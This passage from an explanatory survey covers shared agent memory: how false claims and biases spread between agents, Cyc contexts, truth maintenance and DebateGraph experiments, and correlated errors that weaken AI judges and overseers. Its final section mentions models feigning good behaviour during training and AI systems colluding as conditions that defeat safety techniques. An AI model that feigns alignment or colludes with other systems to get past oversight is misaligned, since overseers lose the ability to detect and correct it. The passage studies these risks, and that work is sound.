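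*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' evidence, calls research on the origin of stored memories underdeveloped. It recommends that each entry include its source, the time of writing, later changes, known conflicts, any withdrawal and a list of where agents used it. If an entry turned out to be false, a company could at least use that list to find out who had relied on it.

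### Passing on a bias without a false claim

Agents can also pick up habits from a shared store. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether an agent picks up a bias from another agent's stored work. The first agent wrote four answers to each open-ended question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which one to keep. A second agent retrieved the kept answers while it worked on new questions. Liu then measured the distance between its answers and those of an agent whose store came from an unbiased evaluator, where zero means no difference.

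With an older model, DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.2 when the stored answers were complete. It fell to 2.0 when another step first merged and summarised them, presumably because summaries remove most of the extra length. Liu also varied the share of biased answers in the store.

| Biased share of the store | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the unbiased agent | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

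The effect grows steadily with the dose, and Liu concludes that there was no observed safe threshold. The upward trend is more convincing than the threshold claim, because the evidence for the low end is weak. A distance can't be negative, so chance differences also produce positive values. Liu reports distances of 6.8, 9.7 and 13.2 for a fully biased store in different parts of the paper, and a value of 1.2 is small compared with that variation. Liu did not test shares below 20%.

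The effect did not appear in the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro or in a single trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bias towards authoritative phrases such as "studies show" did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. One earlier run had shown a strong effect of this kind, but Liu could not reproduce it.

Liu suggests that newer models are immune, perhaps because they follow the task more closely than they follow the examples. But all these distances were exactly zero, which would also happen if the biased and unbiased stores contained the same answers, so the second agent may have had no bias to resist. The models were set to choose their most likely words each time, so the four candidate answers may have been nearly identical, leaving the evaluator no real choice. Liu notes that all candidates scored about the same in the tests of authoritative phrases.

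If such a bias spreads, the admission policies above would not stop it. Each stored answer could be correct, well sourced and free of contradictions, and someone could see the bias only by comparing many answers with a set from another source.

### After a false claim is in

Across all the policies in Li and colleagues' benchmark, 1,695 false claims entered the store and none were removed. The store let agents contest, demote or replace an entry, but none of the policies used these functions, so the benchmark did not test how well correction works. In nearly every affected run, the first false claim entered in the first or second round, so later agents could read it for most of the run.

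Research on agent memory has neglected this stage. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works and finds that they deal with storing and retrieving information far more than with governing or repairing it, and that undoing the effects of a bad entry is the rarest capability. MemClaw, the commercial memory service behind *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, marks an entry as inactive when a newer one replaces it, but this doesn't help with a false claim that nobody has contradicted.

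Some people may put false claims into a store on purpose. The policies in the benchmark can't distinguish deliberate deception from an honest mistake, because both appear as a document supporting the claim. Limiting who can write to the store or assign official labels would reduce the risk from outsiders, but not the risk from a trusted source that is wrong.

Once a false claim has spread, silencing the agents that promoted it may not be enough to stop others from believing it. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared simulated web. A few agents promoted invented claims, and up to 96% of the others came to accept them. When the promoters fell silent, acceptance barely declined, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained.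 Acceptance also stayed high in a version of the experiment where the other agents published nothing, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the original documents cause most of the harm.

Corrections aimed at a particular claim worked better than general warnings beforehand. The measures that Yu and colleagues tried cut the share of agents that accepted the claim from 84% to 28% at best. One reason acceptance didn't fall further may be that deleting or correcting an entry doesn't change what agents have already copied into their own notes. If the pump company discovers that its newest model is not approved for home use, it has to correct the record and find both the agents that read the old entry and the contracts and instructions they wrote from it. A store that logs every read can supply the list of agents, but the company would still have to check their work.

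## Keeping contradictions in the store instead of resolving them

Suppose one agent records that the company's newest pump is approved for home use, and another records that it isn't. The store can return only the top-ranked claim, or it can return both claims with their sources. Agent memories usually return only one because their designers want the store to be consistent. The builders of Cyc, a hand-written knowledge base begun in 1984, also started with a single consistent store, but they gave up that design after five years.

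### Cyc and its microtheories

Cyc contains knowledge that people rarely need to state, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Guha and Lenat (1994), in *Enabling Agents to Work Together*, argue that specialised programs can combine their expertise only if they share "enough" of this basic knowledge. Cyc was therefore meant to be a kind of shared store. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalls that the team at first removed as much context as possible from each statement and put all the statements into one pool.

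A contradiction makes such a pool useless under classical logic, because every claim follows from it. Suppose the pool contains both "the pump is approved" and "the pump is not approved". The first statement implies "the pump is approved or the invoice was paid", since an "or" statement is true if either half is. The second statement rules out the first half, so the invoice must have been paid. The same steps prove any other claim, and also its opposite.

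In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) points out that few real programs would deduce everything from a contradiction. The practical difficulty is that a program can't easily tell which of its conclusions the contradiction affects.

Common-sense statements often contradict each other because most of them hold only in some circumstances. One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses, but in total darkness you can't see anything. If both rules are in one pool, a program can derive both that Ann can see Bob's nose in an unlit cellar and that she can't.

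Cyc now puts each statement into one or more contexts, called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. The rule about noses belongs to a context that assumes sighted people and enough light. A program can apply the rule in the cellar only if these assumptions hold there. The one about light doesn't, so the rule doesn't apply and the answer is no. Each microtheory is consistent, but two microtheories can contradict each other. The online text *Microtheories* gives the example of a system that holds both an everyday theory of physics and a formal one, although some of their facts are incompatible.

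The Cyc team adopted contexts because, as Lenat (1998) writes in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, it had become harder and harder to fit every fact and rule into one flat "world". In 1989, when Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts. R. V. Guha built most of the mechanism and described it in his doctoral thesis.

The team also dropped the numerical certainties it had originally attached to every statement. Nobody knew the real probabilities, and Lenat warns that such a scheme becomes unmanageable when dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treats most statements as true by default and compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

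Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe a tool that warns people extending Cyc when a new statement seems to contradict an existing one. They consider this usually a good thing, because it prompts the person to work out where each statement holds, such as in which years. For example, if the pump is approved for home use in Canada but not in the United States, two entries that seem to contradict each other could both be correct once each names its country.

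But if both entries are about the United States today, one of them is false, and moving them into separate contexts would hide the mistake. Each context would be consistent, and an agent that consulted only one would never see the other claim.

Contexts caused other problems too. In 1998 Lenat called the first version inadequate. Importing a statement from one context into another took so much computing that Cyc allowed only trivial cases, and partly for this reason the team rarely wrote out a context's assumptions. Contexts also caused programs to miss conclusions. Suppose one context contains the rule that every pump approved for home use needs a safety leaflet, and another contains the fact that a certain pump is approved. If a program working in a third context cannot import one of the two, it never concludes that the pump needs a leaflet.

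By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat proposed replacing named contexts with positions along 12 dimensions, such as time, place and topic. People still had to decide where each statement belonged. Lenat and Marcus put the total effort on Cyc at 2,000 person-years by 2023, so a company could hardly do the same for a store that agents write to all day.

### Labelling each conclusion with its assumptions

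De Kleer's method automates part of this work. It is a truth maintenance system, a program that records what each conclusion depends on while another program does the reasoning. Earlier systems kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If two assumptions conflicted, the reasoning program could work with only one of them at a time, which made the alternatives hard to compare. De Kleer's system instead labels each conclusion with the assumptions that support it, so the store as a whole doesn't have to be consistent.

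Suppose the pump company makes three assumptions:

- A: the regulator's letter is about the newest pump.
- B: the engineers' note is about the newest pump.
- C: the warehouse count is up to date.

The letter approves the pump for home use. According to the note, the pump needs a special power supply. The count is 400, and the company has an order for 300 pumps for patients at home.

| Conclusion | Label |
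|---|---|
| The pump is approved for home use | {A} |
| The pump needs a special power supply | {B} |
| 400 pumps are in stock | {C} |
| The company can fill the home-care order | {A, C} |
| Home patients will need a special power supply | {A, B} |

An agent then learns that the regulator never approves pumps with special power supplies for home use, so A and B can't both be true. The system records {A, B} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction. The last conclusion in the table depended on both, so the system removes its label and the reasoning program stops relying on it.

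The other four conclusions keep their labels. The stock figure has nothing to do with the dispute, and the company can still plan the home-care order on the assumption that the letter is about the right pump. Of the eight possible combinations of the three assumptions, only {A, B} and {A, B, C} are ruled out. The program can work out what follows from {A, C} and from {B, C} and compare the results.

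If the company later finds that the letter was about an older pump, it can reject A. The approval and the plan to fill the order then lose their support, while the stock figure stays. A conclusion's label can also contain several sets of assumptions. If a second document independently supported the approval, the approval would still have support after the company rejected A.

Such labels would help a company clean up after a false claim has spread. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair* (2026) tested what happens when someone corrects a fact in an agent's memory but leaves a conclusion the agent drew from the old version. Accuracy on 462 questions was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion still in memory and 99.6% without it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the content of the old conclusion caused the drop.

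De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program predicts measurements by assuming that every component works. If a prediction contradicts a measurement, at least one of the components the prediction depends on is faulty, so the program can limit its search to them. Discarding the measurement to keep the store consistent would remove the evidence of the fault.

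However, the labels don't show which assumption is false. De Kleer's system treats statements as symbols without interpreting them, so the reasoning program must report when two claims are incompatible. It must also report every inference it makes, which AI agents often failed to do in Li and colleagues' benchmark of shared memory.

### DebateGraph: one claim or the whole conflict

AI agents might be able to judge a conflict even without a complete record of assumptions. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* with DebateGraph, a system in which three agents debate a question for two rounds and a judge gives the final answer. The agents draw on a store of short facts from ten long conversations. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object.

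The researchers planted a contradiction for each of 122 questions. For example, if a speaker had said that she worked at a bakery, the researchers might add a claim that she worked at a museum, a workplace mentioned elsewhere in the conversations. They attributed the false fact to a writer outside the debate and dated it 30 days later, so that a rule favouring the newest claim would select it. The agents got no hint that it was planted.

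A single switch controlled what the agents saw when the store found conflicting claims. Under "collapse", they saw only the top-ranked claim. Under "surface", they saw all the claims, ranked, along with who wrote each one, its trust score, how much evidence it had and whether a later claim had replaced it. The agents, the search and the length limit on the retrieved text were the same in both settings.

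Surfacing raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.116 to 0.456, and reduced the number of answers that repeated the planted error from 22 to 7. On 16 questions only the agents under collapse repeated the error, and on one question only the agents under surfacing did. Surfacing cost almost the same as collapse.

Avoiding planted errors explains only part of the gain. Even if all 16 of those answers had gone from completely wrong to completely right, the average would have risen by only 0.13 (16/122), not 0.34. Many of the remaining answers under collapse must have been wrong in other ways.

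One reason could be that collapsing a conflict often removed the true claim, leaving agents with no good answer. Another could be that the planted conflict always concerned the fact the question asked about, so showing the conflict also pointed agents to that fact. They needed that help, because in a separate test a larger search found much more of the relevant evidence but didn't improve their answers. In a company's store, many conflicts would be unrelated to the question, and showing them might help less.

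Collapse was also disadvantaged because its ranking favoured recent claims and the planted ones were always newer. A store that ranked claims by the authority of their source might do much better, at least when its authority labels are right. The experiment is therefore better evidence against resolving conflicts by date than against resolving them in general.

### A search limit that hid the effect

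The researchers first measured a much smaller benefit because the search returned at most 40 facts. It chose them by trust and by how closely they were connected to the people or things in the question, not by relevance to what was asked. A speaker's name might be connected to hundreds of facts, so the search often missed the conflicting ones. It found only 12 of the 51 contradictions planted in that test. When it missed one, the agents saw the same text whether the switch was set to collapse or surface.

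| | At most 40 facts | At most 200 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where agents could see a conflict | 13 of 100 | 109 of 122 |
| Gain in F1 on questions with a planted error | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Gain in F1 where agents could see a conflict | 0.33 | about 0.38 |
| Planted errors repeated, collapse and surface | 5 and 3 of 51 | 22 and 7 of 122 |

The larger search mainly increased how often agents saw a conflict. When they did see one, surfacing helped about as much at either limit. The figure of 0.38 is the total gain divided by the 109 questions where surfacing could make a difference. On attacked questions alone, the lower limit reduced the measured effect by a factor of four. Khan and colleagues report a factor of eight because they compare all the questions in the first test with only the attacked questions in the second.

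A similar problem could affect any shared store. Keeping both claims about the pump doesn't help an agent whose search returns only the one that says the pump is approved.

### Why the trust filter did harm

DebateGraph also filters new claims, partly by whether the store already contains the people and things they mention. The planted claims always passed this check because the researchers had built them from names already in the store. Only 53% of the correct answers were already in the store, so the filter favored a planted claim over a true one that introduced a new name. It rejected none of the 122 planted claims at first, and only three after repairs.

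With the larger search, turning on the filter lowered the F1 score by 0.075. The number of repeated errors rose from 7 to 9, a difference small enough to be chance. The filter did most of its harm through a second function, which marks an existing claim as outdated when the filter admits a new one that contradicts it. It did this 123 times, often to true claims. In those cases, surfacing still showed the agents both claims, but with the true one marked as outdated.

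The results are also limited because all the agents ran on one model, gpt-oss-120b, and only about a fifth of the 603 available questions had answers suitable for planting a contradiction. On a second collection, made from Wikipedia articles, surfacing raised F1 by 0.111 on the 33 questions where agents saw a conflict, but the gain over all 100 questions could have been due to chance.

Agents that received the whole conversation did better still, with an F1 of 0.609 on a set of 100 questions, about half of which had a planted error. This was possible because even the longest conversation fitted in the models' context, but it cost about 13 times as much as using the store. The experiment didn't cover the case where a company's records don't fit in an agent's context and the agent has to rely on a search.

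### An obsolete fact beside the current one

In other experiments, showing agents both claims did great harm. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and a question. They told the models that higher numbers marked newer statements, which replaced older ones. In one condition, the models saw the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, an obsolete version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement.

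Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when the obsolete fact was absent. When it was present, Qwen2.5-7B got 44.6% right and Qwen3-14B got 87.8%. All 50 errors repeated the obsolete fact, even though the current fact was also provided and the instructions explained how to choose between them.

The test made obsolete facts unusually hard to reject because its updates were invented, so the old fact was often true in the real world and the new one false. In one case the models first read that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which he did, and then that Thomas Kyd wrote it. A model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have relied on its training instead of the update. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this from a general tendency to favor old facts. A company's internal facts would seldom have this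 problem. Both models are also small, so stronger ones may well make fewer such errors.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real updates instead, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's change of team. It compared two versions of a store on 468 questions. For each question, both versions returned the same current statement first, but one had overwritten the older statements while the other kept them and returned them below the current one. When the statements had no dates, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the overwritten version and 32.7% with the version that kept older statements. The figures for GLM-4.6 were 97.9% and 68.4%.

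Adding the year to each statement almost eliminated the difference. Qwen then scored 98.3% with or without the old statements, and GLM scored 95.7% with them and 97.2% without. When the statements had no dates, the models had little basis for choosing between them. They could have relied on the order of the results, but they had no indication that the first one was the most recent.

The results are compatible with DebateGraph's because the claims differed for different reasons. Discarding the older claim would have helped every reader in the tests of obsolete facts, where the newer claim was always right, but it would have hidden the truth in DebateGraph, where the newer claim was always wrong. A store that resolves conflicts by date therefore needs a way to distinguish new claims that report a change from those that are mistaken.

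### ExComm: agreeing on facts but not on plans

*ExComm*, a paper from May 2026, describes a compromise between collapsing and surfacing. Four agents work on the same problem in parallel, each with its own list of beliefs and its own plan. After every step, a separate checker looks for facts the agents disagree on. It investigates each disagreement with tools such as a code interpreter or web search instead of taking a vote, then sends its finding only to the agents involved.

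Suppose the agents need the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. One agent answers 96 and another answers 72. The checker tests both numbers in Python, finds that both are divisible, and reports that 96 is larger. Each agent adds this to its beliefs as a suggestion and keeps its original answer. The paper calls this a soft update, as opposed to a hard update that overwrites the old belief.

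Soft updates matter because the checker can be wrong. In one case it confused two units and "corrected" a valid calculation. The agents still had their own calculations, recognised the mistake and gave the right answer. If the checker had overwritten their beliefs, they might all have held the same false belief.

A second component compares the agents' plans. If two agents plan to use the same method, it prompts one of them to try another. In the example, one agent might count down from 100 while the other lists all multiples of 6 and picks those divisible by 8. The agents then have more similar facts but more varied methods, which should make their errors less correlated.

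ExComm averaged 46.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on competition mathematics (AIME) and GAIA, a set of tasks for assistants that use tools. Four independent agents averaged 39.8%, and the best alternative method averaged 40.5%. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, ExComm averaged 62.3%, compared with 56.7% for four independent agents and 57.3% for the best alternative. Every method chose its final answer by majority vote.

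The paper also adapted a method that merges the agents' work at each step and has every agent continue from the merged version, much as agents do with a single official record. With Gemini, this method averaged 42.6%, better than independent agents but worse than ExComm. The agents' work became almost identical, with a diversity score of 4.2 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for ExComm.

The researchers added ExComm's parts one at a time to see which ones helped. "Errors corrected" is the share of an agent's mistakes that it fixed before its final answer, as judged by three AI models given a reference solution.

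| Version, with Gemini | AIME 2024: correct answers | AIME 2024: errors corrected | GAIA level 3: correct answers | GAIA level 3: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 65.3% | 32.6% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| With a checker that overwrites beliefs | 68.3% | 33.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| With a checker that adds suggestions | 71.4% | 33.6% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| With suggestions and varied plans | 72.5% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 25.6% |

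Reconciling facts accounted for most of the improvement in AIME answers but barely changed how many errors the agents corrected. That figure rose sharply only when the system also varied their plans. Perhaps the varied plans produced more disagreements for the checker to investigate, or perhaps they worked better on hard problems. The researchers didn't test varied plans without the checker, so we can't tell which. Some of the differences are also small. AIME has 30 problems a year and the researchers ran each version three times, so the last gain in AIME accuracy amounts to about one answer in 90.

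### When a reader can use a contradiction

A contradiction shows that at least one claim is wrong or incomplete, but the reader needs further evidence to find out which. In StaleBench, years were enough for the models to tell, and ExComm's checker could run a calculation. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, where a true rival claim sharply reduced false answers, an official record may have helped the reader choose. The reader must also be able to use such evidence, and Qwen2.5-7B often couldn't, even with explicit instructions.

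If a fact has simply changed, such as the length of the pump's warranty, the store can mark the old terms as outdated and leave them out of ordinary answers, so readers don't have to choose between versions. It can still keep the old terms for anyone who needs to know what an earlier customer was promised. Deleting them is riskier. Murshed tested a method that lets a model rewrite or delete old entries when a new one arrives. With the smaller of two models, the method deleted facts about people and organisations that the new entry didn't mention, and for 13% of the facts tested, no version appeared in the search results.

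Marking facts as outdated helps only if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, a memory system that Murshed also tested, correctly marked most outdated facts, but its default search ignored the marks. A model that read the search results answered correctly 59% of the time, and 89% of the time when Murshed ranked the facts still marked as valid above the rest.

A dispute over whether the pump is approved for home use is different, because neither claim is necessarily an outdated version of the other. If an agent that answers customers sees both claims and their sources, it can open the regulator's letter or pass the question to someone who can, and avoid promising home use in the meantime, instead of guessing. If the store contains only one claim, the agent has no reason to check the letter or pass the question on.

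Even a store that keeps every contradiction can't reveal an error that all its sources share. ExComm classified the errors of four independent Gemini agents and found that another agent held a conflicting belief in 67% to 72% of cases. In 6% of cases on AIME and 14% on GAIA, all four agents made the same mistake. In the rest, the other agents had said nothing on the subject. The agents had exchanged no information, so the shared errors came from the problem, the tools or the model they all ran on.

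## Overseers that make the same mistakes

A company could add an overseer (a person, model or panel that checks the agents' work) to look for errors that all its agents share. An overseer that reads the company's store will inherit its errors. Denying it access to the store avoids that problem, but an AI overseer may still make the same mistakes as the agents, because AI models tend to get the same questions wrong. Kohli measured how much these shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel of AI judges.

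### Nine judges and a thousand sentence pairs

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, the first might say that a nurse set up a pump in a patient's kitchen, and the second that the patient was in hospital. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as the right answer. The models had no shared knowledge base and did not see each other's answers.

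The panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024 and 2025. Their individual error rates on the pairs ranged from 28% to 36%. Because their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges provided only 2.18 effective votes. Five judges provided 1.96 on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

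The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, about the same as the whole panel, and in three further tests the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. To use the best judge instead of a panel, a company would need enough questions with known answers to identify it.

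All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Independent judges would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer, but these did so 29 times. If a human reviewed only the pairs on which the judges disagreed, they would miss those 29 errors.

Some of these errors are on pairs where the right answer is debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (on 22 of these they split between the two wrong answers), and 36 of the 51 came from the third of the collection on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli's estimate of 94% also adjusts for difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, but not for pairs that people find easy and models find hard. Such pairs make errors coincide even when no model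 has copied another, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of separately written programs.

By the same formula, ten people counted as 5.79 votes on this collection, and as 4.78 and 4.03 on two others. Kohli simulated these groups by drawing ten labels for each pair from the pool of 100, as if the people were interchangeable, rather than following ten actual people. Nine such people would count as about 5.5 votes on the main collection, still far more than the nine models. But the comparison favours people because their most common label defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make is treated as correct, while one that most models make counts against all of them.

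Simple changes to the procedure did not make the judges more independent. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one that helped on some tests and hurt on another.

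### Similar errors from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four possible answers per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

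Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same design. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even across different companies and designs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a company that bought both for independence would have gained almost no independence. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

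Shared errors also distort the scores that AI judges give. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge that uses its own answers as the key gets 80 right, including 56 of the model's 60. Both are then wrong on 16 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts about ten wrong answers and rejects four right ones, so it scores the model at 66 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate ones, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is different.

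Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are often right. The measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65% by chance: 64% where both are right, and just over 1% where both pick the same wrong answer. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Zero means that they agree no more than independent models would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option instead of just its final answer.

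Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Excluding a model from judging its own work therefore doesn't remove the bias.

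In a second experiment, a larger model learned from a small model's labels. The larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's 79.2%. The gain was largest when the two models had made different mistakes before training, presumably because the small model's labels then gave the larger one information it lacked.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, AI overseers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more. The study does not establish what causes this correlation.

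### Judges from 2026

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors coincide more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The table covers 400 such choices from RewardBench, a standard test of judges.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
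|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate. To see why, it helps to work out how often two judges are wrong together. If their error rates are p and q and their errors have correlation r, this happens with probability

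pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Correlation indicates how much a second judge adds to the first, but the number of errors that get past both also depends heavily on how often each is wrong. Two of the three leading models, each wrong 8% of the time, are both wrong on about 4.8% of choices. Two small models, each wrong 34% of the time, are both wrong on about 16%, even though their errors are much less correlated.

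Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to test the common advice to choose an overseer from a different model family. They used a simple classifier to read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models from their internal activity. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. According to the formula, if two overseers are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces them to 6.8%.

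Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, if two models are asked separately and both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this check could prove an error rate of at least 2% to 11%.

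The check would be least useful against a false entry in a store. If the pump company's record wrongly lists the pump as approved for home use, two overseers that read it will both accept "approved" and reject "not approved", so their answers will be consistent but wrong.

Very large panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges counted as only about two votes on ChaosNLI. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted that every model would fail fewer than half as many problems in common. Some of the 17 problems may have wrong answer keys, though, in which case correct answers would have been marked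 as failures.

In other cases, a model on the panel gives the right answer but is outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An overseer that looked into every dissenting answer could do better than the vote, but it would need some way to tell which ones were right, such as checking them against the text of the law.

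### When a mixed panel helps

Mixing models can still improve a panel. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a 2026 paper on checking reasoning, repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for different models in one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Panels with lower correlation were also more accurate. But the gain from mixing almost disappeared on two hard tests where the panel's members were equally strong leading models.

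The best results come from choosing panel members by their actual errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels selected for diversity with panels of equally capable models. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. On a set of graduate-level science questions, they gave 7.3 wrong answers per 100, compared with 9.3 for the other panels. On the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but left 5.5 more questions unanswered. This is usually a good trade for an overseer, because a person can handle the unanswered questions.

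Li and colleagues also raised their judge panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing at most two judges ranked in the top six for individual accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. This helped because the strong judges they removed had mostly duplicated others. Hossain and colleagues' panel of eleven had mixed results. It was less accurate than the three leading models on RewardBench but more accurate on a set of safety questions, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

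Whether two models come from different developers is a poor guide to whether they will complement each other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) predicted that a Gemma model would share fewer errors with a Qwen judge than another Qwen model would, but the Gemma model shared more. The largest gain, 10 points, came from the pairing whose errors were least alike, and the smallest, 3 points, from the pairing whose errors were most alike. This is weak evidence because the paper tested only six arrangements, but it agrees with the other studies. A company can measure this overlap by giving candidate overseers a few hundred questions with known answers and comparing which ones they get wrong.

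The number of errors an overseer flags can also be misleading. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers flagged the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. They made 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, while a reviewer from another model family made 2.3 and was the only one to raise accuracy significantly. The paper attributes the difference to the reviewer's ability, so it is unclear how much the change of family contributed.

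### Safety techniques with common weaknesses

AI developers also use several layers of protection to try to keep models themselves safe, expecting one layer to hold if another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how much safety this adds. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time. As in the beta-factor model, even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten makes them no safer than that single technique.

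Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for training or building safe AI against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
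- Models learn early in their development to feign good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging work turns out to be no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

Training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong training have a sixth weakness, collusion between AI systems. So by this analysis, adding them to training on human ratings covers no new conditions.

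Other combinations look better. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, debate could work against models that feign good behaviour, where representation engineering might fail, while representation engineering covers four conditions that could defeat debate. Both remain vulnerable if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations. (The paper's closing discussion omits this weakness of representation engineering, but the table and the detailed argument include it.)

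Two more techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, share few weaknesses with the first three. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. The main drawback of both techniques is cost, which may keep companies from using them.

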